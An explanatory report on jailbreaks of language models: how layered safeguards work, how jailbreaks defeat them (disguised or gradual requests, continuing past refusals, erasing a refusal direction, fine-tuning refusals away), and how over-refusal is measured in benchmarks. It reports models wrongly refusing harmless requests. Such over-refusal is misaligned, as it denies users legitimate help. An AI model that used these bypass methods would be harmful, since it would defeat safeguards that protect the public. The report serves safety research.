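# Jailbreaks of deployed language models: how much hazardous guidance they yield, and how safety filters trade missed misuse against wrongly refused users

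## What a jailbreak is and which safeguards it has to pass

A jailbreak is a way of wording prompts to a language model so that it answers a request its safeguards should have stopped. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a very large body of text. Some of what they learn could help a person do serious harm, so developers train them to decline certain requests and put filters around them. According to Kumari's newspaper primer *Explained* (November 2026), jailbreaks usually either disguise a forbidden request as an innocent one or lead up to it gradually over several exchanges.

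No developer claims that its safeguards stop every jailbreak. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. The two practical questions are therefore how much dangerous help a jailbreak yields and how many people with ordinary questions the safeguards block.

### The path of a request

When somebody uses a commercial chatbot to seek help making a chemical weapon, the first safeguard is at the account level, before the developer has any text to judge. The developer can rely only on what it knows about the customer, which is little for an ordinary account. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, Anthropic switched both off for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Closer checks are feasible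 for a small group. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how staff vet by hand the customers whom the company exempts from its filters, looking at the organisation's legitimacy and information security, among other things. The vetting takes staff time, and exempted customers' access keys become a target because a thief who steals one also gets the exemption.

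Next the text passes through a safeguard classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads the request, often together with the earlier conversation, and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the request or uses a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. The check adds computation and delay to every request, including harmless ones. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, notes that smaller classifiers cost less but may be less accurate. It adds that a general-purpose model prompted to act as a filter tends to miss harmful requests that are split into innocent-looking pieces or spread across several accounts.

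If the classifier lets the request through, the model itself may still refuse it. Refusal training teaches it to do so with examples of good refusals and feedback that rewards them. The model can use the whole conversation to decide, and refusing needs no second system at run time. But this training changes how the model responds without removing what it has learned, so users can still get hazardous knowledge if they find a framing that the training did not cover. Developers can patch such gaps one by one, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model patched many times can become so cautious that it refuses ordinary medical questions. Refusal training has a poor record as the only defence. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that publicly known jailbreaks could get round the refusals of most models then on the market.

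Once the model starts to answer, a second classifier checks the text as it is produced and can cut it off partway. This catches some requests that looked harmless, because a useful answer usually has to state the dangerous facts even if the question didn't mention them. Delay matters more here because the classifier has to keep pace with the model's writing. Some developers use or study linear probes, which need less computation. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that works on the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while writing) instead of on the text. According to the Frontier Model Forum, probes add minimal delay and can detect a problem even when both question and answer look harmless, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model.

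Whatever gets past these safeguards remains in the logs, if the developer keeps them. Nobody is waiting for a reply when logs are reviewed, so Anthropic can run stronger classifiers on them than it can in real time. Logs also cover many conversations, so a review may find a pattern that no single request reveals. Human reviewers can then look at the unclear cases. They judge ambiguity better than software does, but they are slow, and they have to read customers' private conversations. Log review happens after the model has answered, so its value depends on what the attacker needs. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, in which case detection on the third day still does a lot of good, but it does very little against somebody who needs a single answer.

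As a last step, the developer can sanction the user by ending the session, closing the account or, in severe cases, going to the police. A mistaken ban harms a customer far more than a mistaken refusal. Banned users can also try to register again, so a ban is only as effective as the account checks at registration.

Developers call this stacking of imperfect barriers defence in depth. Suppose two classifiers each miss one harmful request in ten. If their misses are independent, only one harmful request in a hundred will get past both. In practice, a disguise that works on one language model may well work on another, so the misses are probably related and more requests will get through. Stacking also adds false alarms, since two filters that each wrongly stop one legitimate request in a hundred can together stop two.

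Most of these layers are absent when people run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own machines. The developer has no user accounts or logs to check. A company that builds a service on the model can add filters, but a person who wants hazardous answers will run it without them. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but a determined owner can undo this with further training. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which this sometimes took just dozens of harmful examples. Developers can also remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. But the Forum says that much of this material is also useful in medicine or defence, and that users can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

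### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Because the layers are separate, a jailbreak can defeat one of them and still obtain nothing dangerous. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it and published screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply. Anthropic said the hacker had coaxed the model into continuing past its own refusals, a familiar weakness of nearly all such models, but the independent classifiers had stayed in force. It also said that some of the published answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information from public sources. Anthropic has an interest in the dispute, and SecurityWeek cites no outside check of its account. Still, the company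 is right to distinguish the failure of one layer from the failure of the whole system, which depends on what the model produces after it continues past a refusal.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they reach. The mildest kind reaches only the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that a developer blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, which may be harmful. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a whole class of harmful requests. Davies, whose team has tested the safeguards of most leading developers, compares it in *State of Jailbreaks* to a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information, as opposed to a single toxic output. Of the three kinds, the universal jailbreak is the one that would support a project of many steps, where each answer leads to another question.

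The number of universal jailbreaks counted depends on the definition used. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic instead treats universality as a matter of degree, and in its 2025 report, the jailbreak that worries it most must also preserve the detail and correctness of the model's answers.

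### Two ways to be wrong

Every safeguard that sorts requests can err by letting a harmful request through (a false negative) or by stopping a legitimate one (a false positive, also called over-refusal).

| | The system answers | The system blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | False negative: a man planning to poison a relative gets a workable method | Correct block: an extortionist asks for ransomware and gets none |
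| **Legitimate request** | Correct answer: a student gets help with chemistry homework | False positive: a nurse asks at what dose a common painkiller becomes dangerous, and the model refuses |

Sorting requests is harder than it looks in the table, because the poisoner and the nurse might type the same sentence, and a filter that reads only that sentence can't put both in the right cell. This problem arises wherever knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Facts about how a pathogen spreads help people develop vaccines, and could help someone who wants to start an outbreak. The overlap is even wider in computer security, because defenders test their own systems by attacking them. When Anthropic set out in July 2026 what its cybersecurity classifiers should stop, it used four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign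 use. Writing an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) counts as high-risk dual use. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do this every day, and that only the context, meaning who is doing it and with whose permission, separates legitimate from criminal use. It still blocks such requests until it can better tell who is asking.

Making a filter stricter reduces missed misuse but wrongly refuses more users, and loosening it has the opposite effect. A better filter reduces both errors, so a fair test has to measure both on the same system. Scale AI's *Fortress* does this by pairing each of its adversarial prompts with a harmless counterpart. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the adversarial prompts and the worst possible score on the harmless ones.

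### Four separate questions

Public debate about jailbreaks tends to mix up four questions: whether someone can bypass the safeguard, whether the resulting answer is correct and detailed, whether it lets a person do more than they could with a search engine, and how many legitimate users the safeguard blocks.

Testers answer the first question with attack tests. They, or programs they write, try to break the safeguards and report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers, as judged by a stated grader. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon a rate of 5.7% for chemical misuse. That is the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards, not the chance that a user ends up able to make a weapon.

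For the second question, an expert in the subject has to grade the answers. One method compares a jailbroken answer with the same model's answer without safeguards and counts how many of the important details the jailbroken answer keeps. Anthropic used this method in a public challenge that tested an earlier version of its classifiers, and found that jailbroken answers usually contained fewer of them. It acknowledges that this was probably partly because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score.

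The third question is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools and information available to them, which is called uplift. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps someone knock a website offline with a flood of traffic. The model adds little uplift because black-market services already sell such attacks. Measuring uplift directly requires comparing a group that uses the model with a group that does the same task using ordinary resources. Records of real misuse provide less complete evidence.

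Uplift also depends on the baseline, and Anthropic has used two. Its 2025 report on weapons measures harm relative to a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023. Its 2026 proposal for grading cyber jailbreaks uses whatever is available on the day of the assessment, including other AI models. This moving baseline shows a developer whether fixing a particular jailbreak would deprive an attacker of anything. The fixed baseline would register growth in the danger from all models together. The moving one could miss it, because if all models became more useful to attackers at the same pace, a jailbreak of any one of them could keep scoring zero.

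Benchmarks of harmless but alarming-looking prompts and counts of blocked requests in real traffic address the fourth question. The attack success rate gives no indication of the answer.

### Why the strongest defences cover few subjects

Models decline many kinds of request, including requests for help with harassment or fraud, but developers reserve their most expensive safeguards for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and for serious cyberattacks. The first reason is the scale of the possible harm. The member companies of the Frontier Model Forum have each published a framework for severe risks, and the Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the purpose of such frameworks as managing large-scale risks to public safety and national security.

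The second reason is that few people know how to make a weapon of mass destruction, and lack of knowledge is one of the things that stops the rest. Anthropic therefore requires stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy one. Anthropic argues in its safety policy that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and that there is no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace.

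That argument applies less well to cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. Cyberattacks are still on the list. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member's framework names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Because defenders benefit too, developers try to block only part of the subject.

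A short list keeps the filter narrow, so it gets in the way of fewer people, and Anthropic suggests that it also gives fewer people a motive to look for a way round it. The case for the list rests more on how bad the harm could be than on a record of harm done. The same report, in May 2025, called the possibility of AI helping individuals to make and use such weapons uncertain and not yet empirically established. It also acknowledged that Anthropic's protection is weaker against anyone who needs only a little guidance.

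## Experiments inside models: why refusal training makes both errors

Models trained to refuse harmful requests still answer some of them, and they also refuse some harmless requests that contain an alarming word, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a computer process. Researchers have looked for the causes mostly in open-weight models, because outsiders can't see the activations of commercial ones.

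### Two causes proposed in 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes of failures in safety training, and researchers still use their names for them. One is competing objectives: a developer trains a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. Some jailbreaks set up the conversation so that a refusal would disobey an innocent-looking instruction or be an unlikely continuation of the text. The aims also conflict during safety training. The training method of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds, penalises the model for drifting too far from its earlier version, so it never optimises for safety alone.

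The other cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because a model's initial training text is much larger and more varied than its set of safety examples. The model therefore learns abilities, such as reading unusual formats, that the safety examples don't cover, and it may answer a harmful request written in such a format.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, two of the most capable models of the time. They took 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own safety tests and designed attacks around each cause. For every request, at least one attack worked on each model. They then tried their three strongest attacks on 317 further requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked for 96% of these requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. These rates are high partly because the attacker gets several tries at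 each request, and most of the simple techniques worked on fewer than half of the requests. The researchers did not grade the answers for accuracy.

Claude v1.3 is an early example of how reducing missed misuse can cause wrongful refusals. It refused every role-play jailbreak in the test, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but it also refused a harmless control request with the same role-play framing. Other kinds of jailbreak still worked on it.

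Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would solve neither problem. More data does not change what the training rewards, and a more capable model can read more kinds of input, so safety training has more to cover. GPT-4 answered some disguised requests that the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted only because it could not decipher them. They also doubted that a filter much weaker than the model could protect it, because such a filter would miss harmful requests it could not decipher.

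The evidence for this account was indirect because neither company had released its model's parameters. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for particular failures as insufficiently understood. Experiments on open models have since revealed some of the mechanism and revised part of the account.

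### Refusal and harm as separate signals

Each layer of a model produces activations, a list of thousands of numbers that researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature of the text, such as its language or mood, often corresponds to a shift in one direction in that space.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for a direction that corresponds to refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, erasing one direction largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones. For example, when they added the direction to a Google Gemma model and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model declined, saying that yoga can strain the body and could be dangerous.

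The finding helps explain why refusal training is so fragile. Refusal depends on one narrow feature that the model can lose with little damage to its other abilities, so the owner of an open-weight model can remove the safeguard and keep a useful model. Users of a hosted chatbot can't edit activations, but Arditi and colleagues found that some attack prompts weaken the same signal. The yoga answer also bears on false positives, because the model gave a plausible-sounding reason for refusing a request that contained nothing dangerous. If an alarming word in a harmless request pushes the activations the same way, the model would probably refuse that request too.

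*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found families of directions that control refusal, rather than a single direction, spanning up to five dimensions in every model tested. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, also points out that the original demonstration of a single direction was only in English.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether different kinds of refusal have different directions. They compared 11 sets of requests that models decline for reasons such as danger, missing information and abilities the model lacks. One set held harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. The 11 directions differed, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) that was typically between 0.4 and 0.6 and close to 0 for some pairs. Removing the safety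 direction ended most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests they decline for other reasons.

The researchers then strengthened each direction in turn and measured both errors. Their test set had 200 requests in four equal groups: harmful ones that the model had refused, harmful ones it had answered, harmless ones it had refused and harmless ones it had answered. Whichever direction they strengthened, the model refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests, until it refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Joad and colleagues compare the effect to a single control knob. The test is severe because the model had already got half of the requests wrong, and it covers only three models of seven to nine billion parameters. Still, it shows the same trade-off inside the model that appears when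 a developer makes a filter stricter.

A model that refuses too readily might still carry the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this information in three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. They compared activations at the last word of the user's request with activations at the last position before the answer begins. At the last word, harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to refused harmful requests than to ordinary harmless ones, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the ordinary harmless ones. Just before the answer, the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model was about to refuse them.

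To check that these were two separate signals, the researchers added a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The correct answer was no. Strengthening the harm direction changed the model's answer to yes, but strengthening the refusal direction did not. Some of the jailbreaks they studied weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely intact.

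These results revise the 2023 account, which did not distinguish recognising harm from acting on it. In some failures, the model's activations mark the request as harmful but the model answers anyway, and in some wrongful refusals they mark the request as harmless. Adjusting how readily a model refuses then only reduces one error by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a closer link between the harm signal and the decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a filter on the harm signal that performed about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safeguard classifier.

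### Safety training that changes only the first words

Chat models tend to refuse in stock phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues reported in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, that share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned that an apology usually leads into a refusal in ordinary text. Safety training can therefore achieve good test results by changing little more than the opening of the answer.

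Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained and base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They gave both versions the same harmful request and the same beginning of a harmful answer, then recorded the probabilities each version assigned to the next token. They measured the difference between the two sets of probabilities as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the sets are identical. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, a pattern the researchers call shallow safety alignment.

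Simple arithmetic explains why shallow training can look successful:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

If training brings the first factor close to zero, the product is also close to zero, even if the second factor has not changed. The model will then appear safe in a test that poses harmful requests in the normal way. But if the model gets past its usual opening, the rest of the answer follows much as it would have without safety training. This makes the idea of competing objectives more concrete, because once an answer has started, the model's basic training in continuing text inclines it to finish.

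Normal training gives the model little reason to learn to refuse once it has begun to comply. People who write example answers do not start to explain a crime and then break off to refuse. When developers reward the model for its own answers, its answers to harmful requests nearly always begin with a refusal, so developers rarely penalise the harmful text it would write after a different opening.

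Qi and colleagues then supplied the missing examples by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests whose answers often begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. Attacks that control the start of an answer had succeeded 42% to 57% of the time before this training, and succeeded less than 5% of the time after it. The success rate of an attack that searches automatically for disruptive text fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. On a standard comparison of answer quality, the model's win rate fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. But that comparison uses ordinary instructions, so it shows little about how the model treats harmless questions that sound dangerous. The new model also remained vulnerable to further training on harmful examples.

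Later experiments have extended the effect deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, across three models, training in stages suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly in total as a standard method did. The gain held well past the opening, with average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rising from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's scale. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models already carry much of the information that deeper refusals would need. Partway through an answer, the researchers inserted a second copy of the marker that opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there. These activations distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more easily as the text went on, and much more clearly than activations at the answer's ordinary words did.

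### Why harmless requests get caught

The stock phrases that make safety training shallow also contribute to false positives. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal in a public training set into the stock sentence that declines the request and the rationale that explains what is wrong with it. They trained four base models on versions of the data that each had 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests and differed only in the form of the refusals. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell shows scores on two test sets, and the harmless requests are worded similarly to harmful ones.

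| Refusals in the training data | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then rationale | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Stock sentence only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Rationale only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Rationale only, naming the requested act | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

A model trained with the stock sentence refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. When trained on rationales alone, the same model explained it and still refused to help blow up a house. Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern. Its rates of answering harmless requests were 49% and 55% with the stock sentence, and 75% and 77% without it.

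Part of the harm comes from repetition. When Kim and Kim replaced the stock sentence with a neutral phrase thanking the user for the question, the model still answered only 44% and 46% of the harmless requests in the two sets. With 15 different wordings of the refusal sentence, it answered 55% of each set, which is better than with one fixed sentence but worse than with none. Moving the sentence from the start to the end of the refusal raised the scores to 60% and 54%.

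In another experiment, the researchers added the stock sentence only to refusals of training requests that contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256, and then tested the model on harmless requests with that word. For "shoot", the share answered fell from 88% to 72%, while attaching the sentence to any of the other four words left the share for "shoot" at 88% or above. The effect was less specific for "money", where the share answered fell from 60% to 36% when the sentence was attached to "money", but also fell to 42% when it was attached to another word.

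Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable across the versions. That holds on jailbreak-style tests, where the model trained on rationales alone answered 20% of harmful requests on average, compared with 21% when the stock sentence was included. However, on one set of plain harmful requests, the rate rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. The increase is much smaller than the gain on harmless requests, but a developer might not accept it for the most dangerous subjects. The models were small and had far less safety training than a commercial product receives.

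Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trace false refusals to the similarity between requests. A training step that teaches a model to refuse one request also changes how it responds to others. They write the effect roughly as

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

where x is the harmful request in the training data, x′ is some other request, and K measures how strongly training on x carries over to x′. A high K between two harmful requests is useful, because it lets the model generalise. But Lu and colleagues found that K was also high between harmful requests and harmless ones with alarming wording, and that it stayed high throughout ordinary safety training. As training went on, refusals of both kinds rose together. In one small model the probability of a refusal even for a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% partway through.

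Their remedy, contrastive refinement, comes before safety training. They show the model 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless lookalikes, and adjust its middle layers so that the activations for the two groups move apart. They then apply standard safety training, using 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 20,000 ordinary instructions. On the hardest of five sets of harmless requests, the share that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 34% to 71%, while the share of its responses to harmful requests judged safe fell only from 95% to 94%. On the same sets, Llama-3-8B's share of harmless requests answered rose from 59% to 85%, and its share of safe responses fell from 93% to 91%. Adding the harmless lookalikes directly to the safety training data instead raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of harmless requests answered only to 53% and did not raise Llama's.

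The method lowered Llama-3-8B's scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning by five or six percentage points, and a grading model preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the conventionally trained version only 46% of the time. The lookalikes used in training came from one of the five sets of harmless requests, so the high scores on that set are weak evidence of how the model handles new requests. Because the researchers counted refusals by searching for typical refusal words, an evasive answer without those words would count as a real answer.

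Lu and colleagues also report that classifiers that use the internal features of recent models still do poorly at separating harmful requests from ones that merely sound harmful. This is hard to reconcile with the clear harm signal that Zhao and colleagues found. The disagreement matters because methods that steer a model's activations to reduce false refusals depend on telling the two kinds of request apart. Lu and colleagues tested two such methods, which often reduced false refusals but generally lowered the quality of the answers.

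### Safe partial answers

All the methods so far train a model to either answer or refuse. OpenAI moved away from that two-way choice when it trained GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) first describe a weakness of refusal training in dual-use subjects. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model with refusal training, two versions of a technical question about setting off fireworks. It fully answered the neutrally worded version and flatly refused the blunter one, although both sought the same information. A model that judges the user's apparent intent can therefore help a malicious user or refuse a legitimate one, depending on the wording.

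Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives reasons and suggests alternatives. It then practises on safety-related requests and earns a reward for each response:

r = h × s

The score s runs from 0 for a serious violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance. The score h also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the answer helps, either with the task itself or by offering useful alternatives. Suppose a dangerous but complete answer scores h = 1 and s = 0, a curt refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a safe overview scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit requests so that the test is now whether an answer would materially lower the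 barrier to harm.

The cleanest evidence comes from two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. OpenAI tested them on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers to dual-use requests and about as many to plainly benign or malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful for benign and dual-use requests. For malicious requests, they scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale, mainly because the model offered warnings and alternatives where the other version refused. GPT-5 showed a clearer improvement over o3, with safety up by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other ways.

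When the new models failed, their answers tended to be less dangerous, an improvement that a count of unsafe answers would not show. On 620 requests related to biological risks, OpenAI's grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, mostly with its own automated graders. It also asked outside reviewers, who could not see its policy, to compare the two versions' answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, only slightly more than the 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

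In the controlled comparison, however, the safe-completion version gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit acts, though OpenAI thinks these extra failures were probably of low severity. The requests came from ordinary traffic, so the results don't show how well the method holds up against someone who keeps adapting an attack. Such a person may also be able to build on general answers, because dual-use jailbreaks often move from high-level discussion towards operational detail, as Yuan and colleagues themselves observe.

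The gain for legitimate users is hard to express as a lower false-positive rate, because helpfulness scores cover only the answers that the grader judged safe, and a partial answer can score well without giving a researcher the detail she needed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious approach that adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. Users whose legitimate requests are wrongly refused get a better refusal, but still no answer.

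## Benchmarks of wrongful refusal and harmful compliance

Researchers measure the two errors on separate sets of prompts: harmless ones that look dangerous, and harmful ones whose answers a grader (a person or another language model) checks. A single refusal rate over both sets can hide almost everything of interest. Suppose two invented models each face 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts:

| | Model A | Model B |
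|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 480 | 300 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 20 | 200 |
| Overall refusal rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful prompts answered | 4% | 40% |
| Harmless prompts wrongly refused | 4% | 40% |

Both models refuse half of what they receive, but Model A makes 40 mistakes and Model B makes 400.

### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts by hand for *XSTest*, 25 in each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others pair a violent verb with a harmless object, ask for the definition of a crime, or ask how to do something violent in a video game. The researchers made small edits to turn these into 200 unsafe prompts, for example changing a question about killing a computer process into one about killing a person.

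They read every response themselves and counted partial refusals separately, such as an answer that warns against killing time at an airport but then suggests ways to do it. Llama 2, Meta's open model of 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6% when it ran with Meta's original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Without that system prompt, full refusals fell to 14% and partial refusals to 15.6%. Meta stopped recommending the system prompt after this and other criticism. A small model from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the safe prompts but complied with even the most unsafe ones. Adding safety instructions reduced its unsafe answers but raised its full and partial refusals of safe prompts to 18.8%. GPT-4 did best, fully refusing 6.4% of the safe prompts, mostly questions about the private details of fictional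 characters, and answering only one unsafe prompt.

XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) noted that Llama-3-70B could properly answer nearly all of its 250 safe prompts, and they built a much larger set, *OR-Bench*, by machine. An open model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy. It then rewrote each one into five prompts that were meant to be alarming but harmless, like a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe, and about 80,000 prompts passed.

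OR-Bench also has a hard subset of about 1,000 harmless prompts that several leading models had refused, and about 600 harmful prompts to identify models that answer everything. Machine voting lets some harmful prompts pass as harmless. Cui and colleagues compared the voting models with human experts and calculated that, if a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be roughly 1,400 prompts that a model may be right to refuse, so the ideal refusal rate is slightly above zero.

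*FalseReject* (2025) added 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, and its tests of 29 models found that wrongful refusal was still common. The set includes example answers, and further training on them reduced wrongful refusals. A developer who trains a model on the set can no longer treat that model's score on similar prompts as independent evidence.

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because researchers count refusals differently. For the full OR-Bench set, Cui and colleagues searched the responses for typical refusal phrases. On samples from two models, the results differed from GPT-4's verdicts by 2.4% and 1.2%. Kim and Kim used a stricter grader in their training experiments, where overly cautious or partial answers don't count as compliance.

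These sets also don't measure how often ordinary users are refused, because their makers choose prompts that models are likely to refuse. Measuring that rate requires counts from live traffic.

### Whether the two errors move together

In 2024, Cui and colleagues tested 32 commercial and open models on the hard subset and the harmful prompts. Models that refused a larger share of the harmful prompts nearly always refused a larger share of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Anthropic's Claude models of the time refused the most prompts of both kinds, and Mistral's models accepted most of both. Newer versions of a model usually refused fewer harmless prompts than older ones.

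*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026), a much larger audit, reports different results. It covers 7.1 million responses from 21 open-weight models to prompts from OR-Bench, XSTest and two datasets about social groups, ToxiGen (hateful statements) and BOLD (mostly harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia). Two judge models labelled each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table shows some of the OR-Bench results.

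| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all the models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.032, which is practically zero. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that how readily a model refuses harmless prompts does essentially nothing to predict how it treats harmful ones.

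That conclusion depends heavily on Airavata, a small Indian model that is bad at both tasks. Without it, the figures in the paper's appendix give a correlation of about −0.4, so models that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer unsafe answers. With about 20 models, a correlation of that size could still be due to chance. The audit is therefore good evidence that the link is much weaker than the 2024 figure suggests, but it does little to show that no link exists.

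The two studies also used different prompts and measures. The audit's narrow margins of error imply that it used the full OR-Bench set, whereas the 2024 figure comes from the hard subset, whose prompts Cui and colleagues picked because leading models refused them. Cui and colleagues correlated two refusal rates, whereas in the audit a response to a harmful prompt can count as safe without being a refusal, for example if it corrects a false and hateful premise. A model that seldom refuses can therefore still score well in the audit.

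Differences between models reflect how well each one separates harmful from harmless requests, as well as how strict it is, so neither figure shows what happens when a developer makes one model stricter. Joad and colleagues found that strengthening refusal inside a model increased refusals of both kinds of request. Qwen-2.5-7B does better than Llama-3-8B on both wrongful refusal and harmful compliance, but its developer would probably still face a trade-off if it wanted to remove the last unsafe answers.

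The two judges agreed closely on which harmless prompts a model had refused (a correlation of 0.990 across models) but much less on unsafe answers (0.356). On ToxiGen, one judge rated 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsafe and the other 1.12%. They differed mainly over answers that gave partial help or came with a disclaimer. An author checked 50 of the disputed cases by hand and reportedly agreed with the first judge in 47 and the second in 41. These counts add up to more than 50, which would be impossible if the judges had given different labels in every case, so the check doesn't settle which judge to trust.

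The audit's XSTest results also need a correction. Every XSTest percentage in the appendix matches a whole number of prompts out of 450, the combined size of the safe and unsafe sets, but it should be out of the 250 safe prompts or the 200 unsafe ones. The true error rates are therefore probably about twice as high as the published ones. The OR-Bench figures don't have this problem.

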